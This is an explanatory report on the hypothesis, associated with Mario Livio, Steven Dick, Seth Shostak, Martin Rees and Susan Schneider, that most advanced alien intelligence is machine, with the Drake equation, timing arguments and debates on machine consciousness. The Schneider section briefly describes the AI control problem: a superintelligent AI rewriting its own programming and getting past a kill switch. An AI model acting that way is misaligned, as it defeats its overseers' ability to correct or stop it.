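# Mario Livio and the hypothesis that advanced extraterrestrial intelligence is mostly machine

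## The first full argument for machine intelligence in space, up to 2003

Mario Livio is an Israeli-American astrophysicist who writes popular books on science and mathematics. He worked from 1991 to 2015 at the Space Telescope Science Institute, which operates the Hubble Space Telescope. In articles with the British astronomer Martin Rees, including *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* in Scientific American, he argues that biological intelligence may be a brief phase before machines take over, so that most advanced intelligence beyond Earth, if there is any, is artificial.

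In this report, the machine hypothesis is the claim that advanced extraterrestrial intelligence is mostly machine. Such intelligence is usually called *postbiological*, meaning that it began in a living species but no longer runs on a naturally evolved brain. Before Livio's articles, the astronomer and historian Steven J. Dick made the first full argument for the hypothesis in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), which cites Livio for one of its numbers.

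### Births, lifetimes and the silence

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI, is mostly a search for radio or optical signals from other stars. To estimate how many senders the galaxy might hold, astronomers use the Drake equation:

$$N = R_* \times f_p \times n_e \times f_l \times f_i \times f_c \times L$$

N is the number of technological civilizations in the galaxy now. The first six factors are the rate at which suitable stars form, the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, and the fractions of those planets that go on to produce life, intelligence and technology. Their product is the number of new civilizations per year. L is how long each civilization lasts. If one arises every century and each lasts 1,000 years, ten exist at any time, but if each lasts a million years, 10,000 exist at any time.

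The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that the galaxy is old enough for someone to have crossed it many times, yet we see no one. The physicist Enrico Fermi raised it over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. In the 1970s and 1980s, Michael Hart and Frank Tipler argued that aliens don't exist, because a civilization with space travel should colonize the galaxy within a few million years and none is here. Tipler thought this argument strong enough to justify ending SETI. The colonists he envisioned were self-reproducing machines about as intelligent as people and still controlled by their biological builders. Dick pointed out that if the argument is flawed and aliens do exist, such machines may be the main form of intelligence.

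Dick named several predecessors, but none of them had worked out the idea of machine intelligence for the whole universe. Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway argued in 1966 that any society that builds highly intelligent automata must expect them to dominate it. The only way they saw to prevent this was to keep the machines stupid and regularly destroy them or wipe their memories. *Intelligent Life in the Universe*, by Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan, came out the same year and was more widely read. Its last chapter covered artificial intelligence and galactic civilizations, but the rest of the book assumed biological aliens. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted a "postbiological" future for Earth, in which our artificial descendants displace us.

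### Dick's first premise, and what Livio had to do with it

Dick complained that SETI researchers did not follow their own reasoning through. They often said that aliens would be older and wiser than us, but then searched for beings with roughly human technology because their instruments could find nothing else. He wanted what he called Stapledonian thinking, after the novelist Olaf Stapledon, which means following biology and culture over astronomical time wherever that leads.

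Dick began by estimating the maximum age of extraterrestrial intelligence. He reckoned that Sun-like stars started forming about 12.5 billion years ago, in a universe 13.7 billion years old, with enough heavy elements around to make rocky planets. If intelligence then took five billion years to evolve, as on Earth, it first appeared some 7.5 billion years ago, or four to five billion years ago in our own galaxy. He compared this with other astronomers' estimates, which ran from Norris's 1.7 billion years to Kardashev's six to eight billion, with Livio's at 3.7 billion, and took 1.7 to 8 billion years as his range. These figures do not all measure the same thing (Norris's is a median), but Dick is right that a billion years either way does not affect the rest of his argument.

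The figure comes from Livio's *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?*, a short 1999 paper in the *Astrophysical Journal*. Most of it is a reply to the astrophysicist Brandon Carter, who had argued in 1983 that intelligent life is exceedingly rare. Carter started from the coincidence that the evolution of intelligent life on Earth took as long as the Sun will live, to within a factor of two. A star's lifetime and the pace of evolution have no obvious connection, so on a random planet evolution should need either far less time than the star has or far more. If it usually needed far less, Earth would be a strange first example. If it usually needed far more, nearly every planet would lose its star first, and the rare exception would only just have made it in time. Earth looks like such an exception, so Carter concluded that most habitable planets never produce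 intelligent life.

Livio attacked the assumption that the two times are independent. Life on land needs an ozone layer, because ultraviolet light is lethal to cells. Ozone needs oxygen, and in the first phase of its build-up (2.4 billion years on Earth) the oxygen comes from ultraviolet light splitting water vapor. A smaller star lives longer but gives off less of that light, so the wait is longer too. With standard relations between a star's mass, brightness and lifetime, Livio got

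$$\frac{\tau_l}{\tau_*} \simeq 0.4\left(\frac{\tau_*}{\tau_\odot}\right)^{1.7}$$

where τₗ is the time until land life appears, τ* the star's lifetime and τ⊙ the Sun's. For the Sun the ratio is 0.4. For a star that lives 1.7 times as long it is already about 1, and beyond that land life comes too late. Since long-lived stars outnumber short-lived ones, most of the planets that do produce intelligence should lie near the limit. The coincidence is then what one would expect, and it tells us nothing about rarity.

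Livio offered this only to show that such a link could exist, and conceded that Carter's argument holds again if the link is loose enough. A few years later, in *Cosmology and Life*, he still called that argument "quite powerful and not easily refutable". *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (2009) ranks Livio's reply as one of the two most pertinent criticisms of Carter, and notes that it disputes his premise, not his logic. *How Special Is the Solar System?* (2018) lists Carter's argument among the reasons a few researchers still think intelligence may be exceedingly rare in the galaxy, along with the Fermi paradox and the absence of any physical law that makes life grow complex.

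The date that Dick borrowed comes from the second half of the paper, where Livio considered only carbon-based civilizations and assumed that they would follow the peak of cosmic carbon production. Most carbon comes from medium-mass stars, which shed it late in life as they become planetary nebulae, glowing shells of gas. Livio used the measured history of star formation, and a colleague ran a computer model of how populations of stars age. Planetary nebulae, and so carbon production, peaked when the universe was about 5.6 billion years old, somewhat after star formation did. Livio added the time that intelligence needs to develop and concluded that civilizations should emerge when the universe is 10 billion years old or somewhat more. The date would be earlier if the rate of star formation was flatter in early times than he assumed.

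Dick read this as the date of the *first* civilizations and subtracted it from 13.7 billion. Livio had given it as the *most likely* time, in a universe he took to be 13 billion years old, so Livio's numbers give a typical head start of at most three billion years, which is still more than enough for Dick's purpose. Livio does not mention machines in his paper, and he ends by warning that the calculation does not show that any civilizations exist, only that it is "at best premature" to say they don't.

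### From long lives to machines

Dick's second premise concerns L, the lifetime of a technological civilization, because an early start matters only if the civilization survives. His one data point was humanity, which has had radio for about a century, so L is 100 years or more. Sagan and Frank Drake, who devised the equation, usually guessed about a million years, and some pessimists guessed 10,000. Dick doubted that even a nuclear war would kill everyone. He worried more about natural disasters, with an impact big enough to bring down civilization perhaps every 300,000 years and mass extinctions like the one that killed the dinosaurs every few tens of millions. A civilization that cannot overcome such disasters therefore lasts tens of millions of years at most, while one that can, or that has moved a self-sufficient part of itself into space, might last for billions.

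Dick then argued that cultural evolution matters more than biological evolution over long periods, because the human brain has not changed in 100,000 years while culture has changed radically. Among the technologies that might drive cultural evolution, he expected artificial intelligence to dominate, because nanotechnology helps to build it and space travel spreads it, while the structure of the brain limits genetic engineering. He extended the argument to other societies through his Intelligence Principle, that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". Any society that can improve its intelligence will do so, or "fail to do so at its own peril". He also assumed that machines can match human intelligence, and said openly that this was in dispute.

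Dick turned this into stages. A technological civilization is biological for its first 100 years, a mixture of humans, cyborgs and genetically engineered people from 100 to 1,000 years, and postbiological after that. The argument applies widely because 1,000 years is very short by astronomical standards. A civilization only has to survive for longer than it takes to design, build and launch its successors, rather than for a million years.

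Dick's argument posed a problem for SETI. Machines don't need a planet or a Sun-like star, and Dick thought they would be more likely to talk among themselves, or listen, than to send signals to less advanced civilizations like ours. If L, the lifetime of a technological civilization, is large, other civilizations may be beyond our understanding, and if it is small, there are hardly any to find.

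### One in a million

Dick also calculated that if the biological phase lasts about 1,000 years and the machine phase about a billion, "only one in a million civilizations are biological". As in the Drake equation, the number of civilizations in each phase is the birth rate multiplied by the length of the phase, so the birth rate cancels out of the ratio. For example, if a new civilization appears every 1,000 years, then at any moment one is in its biological phase and a million are in their machine phase.

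He did not try other numbers. The variations that follow are this reference's own, and they keep the birth rate constant:

| Assumption | Biological share of civilizations at any time |
|---|---|
| Dick's case: all turn into machines after 1,000 years, and the machines last a billion | one in a million |
| 1% stay biological and also last a billion years | about 1% |
| All turn into machines, but the machines last only 1,000 years | half |
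| One in 1,000 builds machines that last a billion years; the rest die out after 1,000 years | about 0.1% |

The last row supports the machine hypothesis with a surprising result: machines can be the majority even if very few civilizations build lasting ones. But this depends on machines outlasting biological societies. If they don't, the machine share falls to half. If a few biological societies last as long as the machines, their share of the total equals the share of civilizations that take that path, which nobody knows.

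Dick suggests that machines should last longer because they can be repaired and upgraded, can tolerate vacuum, radiation and extreme temperatures, and can pass everything they know to their successors. These are good reasons to expect durable hardware, but weaker ones to expect a durable society. A civilization of machines could presumably ruin itself too, and Dick has no data on that.

### How good is the Intelligence Principle?

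The principle is meant to rule out the second row of the table. If every society that can improve its intelligence does so, no society stays biological for a billion years.

Dick acknowledged that his argument had little support. He reviewed theories of how cultures change, from fixed stages of progress to sociobiology and memes, and found that "a widely accepted theory or mechanism of cultural evolution is lacking". Even a good theory, he added, would not predict our own future, let alone that of extraterrestrials. He relied instead on extrapolating current trends and on an argument from selection, which held that larger brains let *Homo sapiens* outcompete other hominids and that a society that falls behind in intelligence will likewise lose to one that does not.

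That argument depends on competition between rivals, so it is persuasive for states in an arms race but much less so for a planet with a single government, or one that agreed early on not to alter its inhabitants' brains. Dick considered Francis Fukuyama's case for regulating biotechnology to protect human nature, and answered that such objections may lose their force over the longer term. He may be right, but this answer only restates the principle. Human history offers little evidence either way. For 100,000 years people improved their knowledge but had no means of improving the brain, so no society had the choice that the principle is about.

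In *Have Aliens Evolved Into Intelligent Machines?*, a Daily Beast excerpt from a 2023 book, Jaime Green objects that Dick writes "cultural evolution" when he is describing technological evolution. A culture can also advance in its arts or in how well it cares for its members, and neither obviously leads to machines. The objection is fair, but Dick's argument requires only that enough cultures develop advanced technology.

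Another difficulty concerns what happens after the change. *Against the Empire* (2008) argues that once a species has become postbiological, its old biological drives should become largely irrelevant. Dick supports the principle with Darwinian competition, yet he also uses it to predict what the machines will want. If the old drives fade, the machines may also lose the urge to become more intelligent, and perhaps the urge to survive, on which the billion years depend. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* still uses the principle as a starting point for rethinking the search.

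### A simulation with the answer partly built in

In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, De Visscher (2020), a chemical engineer at Concordia University in Montreal, tried to deal with the unknowns by averaging over them. De Visscher calculated two linked Drake equations, one for biological and one for artificial intelligence, at least 100,000 times per run, with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. For example, star formation ranged from 1 to 100 stars a year, and the chance that life leads to intelligence from 0.001 to 1. The chance that an intelligent species learns to communicate between the stars ranged from 0.01 to 1. De Visscher squared that chance to get the chance that the species builds an AI that can do the same, assuming that this extra step is equally likely. Lifetimes ranged from 100 years to ten billion, with a median of 1,000 years for biological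 intelligence and a million for artificial.

| Scenario | Milky Way: artificial | Milky Way: biological | Milky Way: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 48.2% | 15.7% | 36.1% |
| Biological intelligence lives as long as AI | 48.0% | 29.1% | 22.9% |
| AI lives longer still (median 100 million years) | 75.0% | 3.4% | 21.6% |

Across the visible universe, AI prevailed more than 99% of the time in all three scenarios. When De Visscher made the origin of life so unlikely that the galaxy was empty in about 95% of runs, AI still prevailed more often than biological intelligence, in 3.5% of runs compared with 1.5%.

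These percentages support Dick less strongly than they appear to, because De Visscher counted a galaxy as dominated by AI whenever it held at least one artificial intelligence, however many biological ones it also held. In the second scenario, the median number of biological intelligences in the Milky Way is 68, and the median number of artificial ones is 0.68. Biology would easily win that scenario by a head count, but it loses under this rule. The defense of the rule is that an AI would spread orders of magnitude faster than its makers, making long, fast jumps and filling in the space behind more slowly. That may well be true, but it is an assumption about behavior that is not part of the Drake equation, and it determines the result in the equal-lifetimes case.

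De Visscher also offers a solution to the Fermi paradox, suggesting that we notice nothing because the machines have no interest in us and use resources too efficiently to leak signals. This seems inconsistent with the model, which is meant to count *detectable* intelligences.

### A way back to biology

Dick's stages and De Visscher's equations also assume that minds move only from biology to machines. The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf (2016), in his *Aeon* essay *Where do minds belong?*, suggests that minds may have been moving back and forth between living bodies and machines for a very long time. He sees the appeal of the usual account, in which machines far enough beyond us might be unrecognizable and their messages indistinguishable from noise, which would explain why we have not detected them.

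Scharf's doubt is about energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. He estimates that running a copy of one on the computers of 2016 would take roughly the output of the Three Gorges Dam, the largest power station in the world. Running copies of all 7.3 billion people then alive would take about 800 times the solar power that reaches Earth. If biological brains need that much less energy to think, a machine civilization short of energy would have a reason to return to them.

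The figure is a weak limit on machines because it describes one year's hardware and applies to copying a whole brain, and an artificial mind need not be such a copy. But the suggestion of a return to biology does not depend on the figure. It bears directly on Dick's ratio, since a lineage that spent half of its billion years in living bodies would count as biological half the time. Scharf does not oppose the machine hypothesis. He told Green that it makes more sense to imagine machine intelligence lasting for millions of years, because biology copes badly with interstellar radiation and long journeys, but that a machine era is only one possible path.

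Cirkovic (2018) goes further in *Post-postbiological evolution?*, arguing that in many scenarios postbiological evolution would turn back and merge with the living universe, until the products of culture were indistinguishable from nature. An astronomer observing such a civilization could not tell which side of Dick's ratio it belonged on.

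## Three later versions: Shostak, Schneider and Rees

Dick thought that machines would need neither a planet nor a Sun-like star, which left SETI without an obvious place to look. Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, took up that problem in *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care* (2009), a conference talk published as a paper in *Acta Astronautica* in 2010. Martin Rees and the philosopher Susan Schneider published their own versions a few years later. Rees wrote more about what a signal would be like, and Schneider asked whether the machines would be dangerous and whether they would feel anything.

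### Shostak's argument from timescales

Shostak based his argument on how soon thinking machines follow radio. According to Wall's *Electronic E.T.* (2016), a report on one of Shostak's later talks, he dated radio to around 1900 and the computer to 1945. He thought it made no difference whether thinking machines arrive in 2045 or 2250, because either way a society that can send radio signals builds its successors within a few centuries. In Gizmodo's *If We Ever Meet Aliens, They'll Probably Be Robots*, he estimated 50 years from radio to computers and probably another 50 to 100 to AI. Searches of habitable planets may therefore be "chasing a very short-lived prey".

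Dick had allowed 1,000 years before the machines take over, so Shostak's window is several times shorter. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) similarly argues that accelerating technology shortens the period in which we could detect a civilization. But the evidence still comes from one planet, where the arrival of thinking machines was still only a forecast. To apply the dates elsewhere, Shostak has to assume that other societies also build better minds once they can, which is Dick's Intelligence Principle.

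Shostak expected machines to overtake biological intelligence because engineering is much faster than natural selection. In *When Will We Find the Extraterrestrials?*, a 2009 talk at Caltech, he said that evolution took about 60 million years to turn a knee-high animal into the modern horse, while his own computers became 1,000 times faster in 30 years. He argued that human brains can't grow much because women already have trouble giving birth to babies with large heads, and that brain implants would help only for a while. He compared implants to putting an engine in a horse, since sooner or later one gets rid of the horse and builds a car.

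Shostak also said that 20 years after a desktop computer matches one human brain, it will match the whole species. By his own figures, it would take about 50 years, because matching seven billion brains requires about 33 doublings, and elsewhere in the talk he used a rate of one doubling every 18 months. By 2010 he had cut the wait to five years, according to *Looking for E.T.?*, which also quotes him as saying that an AI could direct its own evolution. The difference hardly matters to his main argument, since both five and 50 years are negligible next to the age of a star.

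He also concluded, more boldly, that because machines improve so quickly, the first ones to appear may dominate the intelligence of the whole galaxy. Even light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so a lead of a few decades would be too short, but Dick's estimates make leads of many millions of years plausible, and those might be enough. If the first machines do dominate, we would learn little from counting civilizations, as Dick did.

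Shostak concluded that any signal we pick up will probably come from a machine. This requires machines to emit something we can detect, and Dick had doubted that they would want to talk to us. The share of machines that must be detectable depends on how long they last. If biological societies are detectable for 200 years and their machines last a billion years, most detectable senders are machines as long as we can detect more than one in five million of the machines at any time. If the machines last only 10,000 years, that threshold rises to one in 50. Shostak could therefore be right even if very few long-lived machines were detectable, but not if all of them were silent for the same reason.

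### Energy or cold?

Shostak said in Popular Science's *Search For Aliens Should Include Intelligent Machines, Says SETI Astronomer* that searchers could spend "at least a few percent of our time" on places that would suit machines and the rest on Earth-like planets. Machines need energy to run and matter for repairs, so he suggested looking at young, hot stars and the centers of galaxies, as Edwards (2010) reported in *SETI may be looking in the wrong places*. He later suggested also searching along the lines on the sky that connect two energy-rich places, where we might intercept messages between machines.

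The advice is hard to reconcile with a bet Shostak made at Caltech. He promised everyone in the audience a cup of coffee if SETI found nothing within two dozen years. He based the bet on how fast telescopes could search the nearest million star systems and on guesses of how many civilizations are broadcasting. That calculation doesn't apply if the senders have left for the galactic center.

Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury also assume postbiological civilizations, but in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* they expect them at the opposite end of the galaxy, in the cold outer disk. Their reason is that heat limits computation:

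$$I_{\max} = \frac{\Delta E}{k_B T \ln 2}$$

Here I is the number of bits that a computer can process with energy ΔE at temperature T, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At half the temperature, a computer can process twice as many bits with the same energy. Starlight warms any solid object in space, and there is less of it farther from the galactic center. In the outermost regions, the limit rises with the square root of the distance, so a computer twice as far out can do about 40% more computation with the same energy.

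The outer disk is also safer, because supernovae and gamma-ray bursts do little harm beyond about 50,000 light-years from the center. Heavy elements are scarcer there, but Ćirković and Bradbury count this as an advantage. Stars waste most of the energy they release when they make those elements, and machines could fuse the leftover hydrogen with less waste. The migration stops as matter thins out toward intergalactic space. The most likely place for these civilizations is therefore a ring around the edge of the galaxy, where Ćirković and Bradbury imagine them as compact and more like city-states than empires.

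They offer this as a solution to the Fermi paradox, because such civilizations would be far away, waste little energy and have little reason to talk to us. They predict that conventional radio searches near the Sun will find nothing. That has held so far, but it is weak support because an empty galaxy would give the same result. They also propose looking for the infrared glow of huge structures, including at the edges of other spiral galaxies, which would be a better test.

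Shostak also suggested Bok globules, small dark clouds of gas and dust at about −441 °F (10 kelvin), where machines could get rid of heat easily. Ćirković and Bradbury considered the interiors of larger cold clouds, but thought most civilizations would avoid them because such clouds form stars and break up within about a million years.

The equation helps explain the disagreement, because the amount of computation depends on both energy and temperature. Cooling a computer from room temperature to the 2.7 kelvin of empty space raises the limit on computation per unit of energy by a factor of about 110. A hot, massive star can give off 100,000 times as much power as the Sun. Machines should settle near such a star if they want to compute as much as possible right away, but move to the cold if they want to make a fixed stock of fuel last. Ćirković and Bradbury assume that advanced civilizations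 maximize efficiency, and admit that this is their most controversial assumption. The machine hypothesis doesn't settle which goal the machines would have, so astronomers can't use it alone to decide where to point a telescope.

### Rees on brains, space and strange signals

Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* in the magazine Nautilus on October 15, 2015. That September, astronomers had reported a star with an irregular flicker, and some people were speculating about alien structures around it. Rees argued that if we ever identify extraterrestrial intelligence, it will very likely be a machine.

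Rees argued that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of "wet" brains, and that ours may already be close to the maximum. He thought it remarkable that brains little changed since our ancestors lived on the African savannah can understand atoms and galaxies at all. There may be important facts that we can no more grasp than a monkey can grasp what a star is. He went too far in adding that no such limits apply to silicon computers, since they also have to get rid of heat, but they can at least be larger than a human brain and run at lower temperatures.

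Like Dick, Rees thought that machines are better suited to space than we are. He pointed out that a trip beyond the nearest stars takes longer than a human lifetime, and that in zero gravity, machines could use material from asteroids or moons to build much larger structures than they could on a planet. Rees allowed that biological travelers could also cross the galaxy if they had mastered hibernation or become immortal.

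The last part of Rees's argument is about timing and resembles Dick's and Shostak's. Rees estimates that humans may have only one or two more centuries before machines overtake them. Life elsewhere is unlikely to have developed on the same timeline as life on Earth, so we would be very unlikely to find another species in the same "brief sliver of time". Rees and Livio later repeated much of this passage in Scientific American.

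Rees's most original idea is that anything we detect would probably be a by-product of some enormously complex machine, or even a malfunction, rather than a message. This avoids Dick's worry that machines won't want to talk to us, because a machine can leak radiation without trying to communicate. But such emissions would be harder to recognize. Efficient compression removes a signal's predictable patterns until it looks almost like noise, and Rees compared us to a radio engineer who knows only AM and is trying to decode modern wireless traffic. He also warned that "civilization" may be the wrong word, since the source could be a single mind.

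Although he expected machines to prefer deep space, he gave the conventional advice to start the search with Earth-like planets around long-lived stars. This fits his view that we would recognize only a small and unusual fraction of the intelligence out there, the part that resembles us. He put the chance of success at no more than about 1%, but still thought the search worthwhile because so much is at stake.

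### Schneider and the case for staying quiet

Schneider, then at the University of Connecticut, set out her version in *Alien minds* (2015), a chapter in a book that Dick edited, and in *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien*, an essay that Nautilus published in December 2016 and reposted in 2020. She prefers "postbiological" to "artificial" because the line between biological and synthetic is blurry. A brain that reached superintelligence through enhanced neural tissue would be postbiological, though many people wouldn't call it an AI. Someone could also build a computer entirely from living material.

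Schneider's choice of word makes the hypothesis easier to defend. Scharf's scenario, in which machines return to living bodies to save energy, counts against Dick's version if the question is whether minds are made of metal, but not against Schneider's if the machines designed those bodies.

Schneider pointed out that neurons reach a peak of about 200 hertz, while transistors in microprocessors run at gigahertz speeds, millions of times faster. This compares only individual components. A brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once, and Schneider wrote that the human brain was still far more intelligent than a computer. Over astronomical times, the durability that Dick had already stressed matters more than speed, and Schneider added that an AI can keep backups and run in several places at once.

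She then argued, as Dick had not, that contact with alien AI could be more dangerous than contact with biological aliens if the oldest civilizations in the galaxy have built machines they might not be able to control. The control problem is how to keep an AI far more capable than people within limits that people set. Such an AI could rewrite its own programming and get past a kill switch, and its makers may be unable to predict its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had made the problem widely known, and Schneider was already discussing it in February 2015, in UConn Today's *Philosopher Ponders ‘Alien Minds’ for NASA*.

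This led Schneider to oppose Active SETI, which means deliberately sending strong signals to other stars. The best-known example is the message Frank Drake and Carl Sagan sent from the Arecibo telescope in 1974 toward a star cluster 25,000 light-years away. Schneider thought that most advanced civilizations would have no interest in us, but that one hostile civilization among millions could be catastrophic. She therefore argued that we should not draw attention to ourselves until we are confident that superintelligent AI is no threat.

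Supporters of Active SETI reply that our radio and radar signals already reveal our presence. Schneider answered that these signals are weak and soon fade into the galaxy's natural noise. Supporters also say that a superior intelligence could find a way to communicate that we would understand, if it knew we were here. Schneider accepted this as a reason to send signals, but thought the danger outweighed it. She suggested that we may have to wait until our own superintelligent AIs can tell us how safe the galaxy is.

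If the control problem is as hard as Schneider thinks, even a kind species may have left dangerous machines behind, so evidence that the builders were peaceful would be little comfort. It is less clear that silence protects us. Shostak noted at Caltech that oxygen in Earth's atmosphere has been visible from a distance for two billion years. He meant this as a reason aliens might signal us, but it also means that staying quiet hides only our technology. An old machine intelligence looking for living planets would have had plenty of time to notice Earth.

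### Would the machines feel anything?

Schneider seems to take different positions in her two texts on whether such machines would be conscious, meaning whether it would feel like anything to be one. In the abstract of another version of her chapter, *Alien Minds*, she concedes that we can't be certain superintelligent aliens can be conscious, but says they probably would be. In the Nautilus essay, she suggests that the most intelligent systems will not be conscious.

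The more hopeful version can't date from 2009, as one catalogue lists it, because the abstract discusses Bostrom's book, which came out in 2014. The two texts are therefore at most about two years apart, not seven. The 2015 chapter leaves the question open, and Schneider doesn't say in the essay that she is correcting herself. It is safer to conclude that she found a new reason for doubt than that she reversed her position.

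The new reason is efficiency. In people, consciousness goes with slow, deliberate attention to unfamiliar tasks, while an experienced driver on a familiar road can rely on nonconscious processing. A superintelligence that had mastered everything could rely on it all the time, and might do better to eliminate consciousness. Conscious experience could then be "a blip" on a cosmic scale.

This argument depends on the machine running out of new problems, but a machine that keeps improving itself, as the Intelligence Principle requires, keeps reaching problems it has never solved. The connection between consciousness and unfamiliar tasks also comes from human brains, and a machine might handle novelty differently, consciously or not.

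Schneider had other reasons to doubt that machines would be conscious. Silicon seems less suited than carbon to complex life, so it may also be less suited to consciousness. Companies might choose not to build conscious machines, to avoid accusations of slavery. She proposed a test for silicon. If doctors someday replace parts of the brain that support consciousness with chips, patients may notice whether some of their experience disappears.

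Schneider thinks that whether the machines are conscious affects our safety as well as theirs. A conscious machine could recognize from its own case that we have experiences, and might value us for it, while a machine without consciousness would have no experience of its own to reason from.

### An unlikely coincidence

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, approach the question without choosing a theory of consciousness. The two philosophers circulated a preprint in November 2024. They consider beings that are "behaviorally sophisticated", or capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, whatever goes on inside them. They assume that such beings arise independently at least 1,000 times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies. They argue that if only humans,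 or humans and a few others, were conscious, we would be extraordinarily lucky, as if we were at the exact center of the universe. Without evidence for such luck, they conclude, we should assume we are not special.

This alone doesn't show that most sophisticated aliens are conscious. If only 10% of them were, we wouldn't have been very lucky to be conscious ourselves. Schwitzgebel and Pober therefore add that a division between conscious and nonconscious beings should go along with some other important difference. Until we find such a difference, we should presume that a behaviorally sophisticated alien is conscious.

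Schwitzgebel and Pober make an exception for mimics. A viceroy butterfly looks like a toxic monarch because predators avoid monarchs, so its wings are poor evidence that it is toxic. A language model writes like a person because its developers trained it to match human text for human readers, so its words are poor evidence that it is conscious, though they don't show that it isn't. But the builders of an alien space probe would presumably have designed it to explore and repair itself, not to appeal to humans. Schwitzgebel and Pober therefore extend their presumption of consciousness to aliens "even if they have a technological origin".

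This answers Schneider's worry about materials directly, but her worry about efficiency less completely. If machines vastly outnumber biological minds and no machine is conscious, we belong to a tiny conscious minority, which is the kind of luck that Schwitzgebel and Pober find implausible. But if every species starts out conscious and loses consciousness only when machines take over, humans are a typical young species. Whether we would be special depends on whether we count minds or lineages.

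In a separate working paper, *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel apply the argument to what minds are made of. Even carbon-based life could use different amino acids from ours, or build silicon into its molecules in sulfuric acid, like that in the clouds of Venus. So sophisticated species probably differ in their chemistry. If a fair number of them are conscious, it would be strange for every conscious one to share our chemistry.

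They do not rely on the familiar thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain's neurons with silicon chips one at a time and the patient notices nothing. They accept the objection that no chip could do everything a neuron does, because neurons respond to blood flow, diffusing gases and many other biological details. The objection also limits what Schneider's test could prove. If a patient lost some experience, the chip might have been a bad substitute for that part of the human brain, and silicon might still support a different kind of consciousness.

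The two philosophers disagree about what the argument from alien chemistry implies for silicon. Pober thinks we should assume that current computer chips can't support consciousness until we have a reason to believe otherwise, and the argument doesn't provide one. Schwitzgebel replies that once we accept minds made of unfamiliar materials, anyone who wants to exclude silicon needs an argument for doing so. In *Aliens Probably Have Consciousness*, a June 2026 interview in Nautilus, he described himself as somewhat skeptical about future conscious AI and Pober as more skeptical. An alien machine that ran on chips like ours would be a difficult case for Pober, because its behavior would be a reason to presume that it is conscious, while its material would be a reason to presume that it isn't.

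## What Livio has argued since 2015

Livio's 1999 paper on extraterrestrial civilizations did not mention machines. He took up the machine hypothesis gradually, in one short text of his own, one article with another astrophysicist and two with Rees. Over those years he made firmer claims about the machines but grew less sure that any extraterrestrial life exists to build them.

### Humans as machines that think

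Every year the website Edge put one question to about 200 thinkers, and in 2015 it was "What do you think about machines that think?" Livio (2015) opened his answer, *Intelligent Machines*, with two warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking, that a more advanced alien civilization would probably destroy us and that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Livio noted that together they could mean we should neither look for aliens nor build superior machines.

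In the answer, which he posted in full on HuffPost, Livio wrote that nature had already made machines that think, namely humans, and could have made others on habitable planets elsewhere. He argued that about half of the Sun-like stars in the Milky Way are older than the Sun, so if evolution on Earth was not entirely atypical, the galaxy could be full of "machines" that are ahead of us by as much as a few billion years. The quotation marks are Livio's, and nothing in the answer suggests that these beings are artificial. He discussed AI only as a human project, in a race with the search for alien life.

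Livio thought that we have almost no choice about whether to pursue AI or the search for extraterrestrial life, because human curiosity has proved unstoppable. This doesn't answer Hawking's question of whether the two projects are safe. Livio expected AI to have the advantage in the race, since it promises enormous profits while the search for life depends on space agencies. But he expected the discovery of alien intelligence to be the greater philosophical revolution. He wrote that intelligent civilization is humanity's "last bastion for being special" and that finding another one would rival the Copernican and Darwinian revolutions combined. He thought that showing intelligent life to be exceedingly rare would rival them too.

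### The idea appears in 2017

Livio and Joseph Silk, an astrophysicist in Paris and at Johns Hopkins University, reviewed the search for extraterrestrial life in *Where are they?* (2017), an article for *Physics Today*. Most of the article is about finding oxygen and other signs of simple life in the atmospheres of distant planets. At the end, on what they called a speculative and perhaps pessimistic note, they suggested that biological intelligence may be only a very brief phase before artificial intelligence becomes dominant. The machines would probably live in space, because gravity helps life to begin but is a liability afterwards. We might not recognize their signals. Livio and Silk added that if such machines predominate, that could perhaps explain the Fermi paradox.

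Livio published the main claims of the machine hypothesis four years before his first article on it with Rees, though only in two paragraphs and with hardly any argument. Rees's solo essay had come out 17 months earlier.

The 2017 article improved the astronomy behind the claim about timing. Livio had calculated in 1999 that other civilizations typically had a head start of at most three billion years. Livio and Silk cited a newer study of planet formation over cosmic history, according to which about 80% of today's Earth-like planets may be older than Earth. Most stars are red dwarfs, which age extremely slowly. The brightening Sun will end Earth's biosphere in about a billion years, but a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass shines for about two trillion.

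Livio and Silk also argued in the article that energy use is "virtually impossible to conceal". A civilization that lives on starlight or nuclear fusion has to get rid of waste heat, which should show up as infrared radiation. This is a problem for the proposed solution to the Fermi paradox, because machines could send messages that look like noise and still be easy to notice.

Livio and Silk described two cases in which astronomers had looked for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. A satellite survey of about 100,000 galaxies found five red spiral galaxies with more infrared and less ultraviolet light than star formation would easily explain, but ordinary dust might explain the difference. The other case was the flickering star that had prompted Rees's essay. It sometimes lost 21% of its brightness for days and had faded by about 19% over a century. Livio and Silk thought it considerably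 more likely that the star had swallowed a planet than that someone was building a giant structure around it.

### The two articles with Rees

Livio and Rees had already written papers together on anthropic reasoning (2005) and life in the multiverse (2018). Their first article on aliens was *If Aliens Exist, Here's How We'll Find Them*, in Nautilus, and their second was the Scientific American article. In *Select Popular Science Writing*, Livio dates the first to February 24, 2021 and the second to June 1, 2023, although some people cite the second as 2024.

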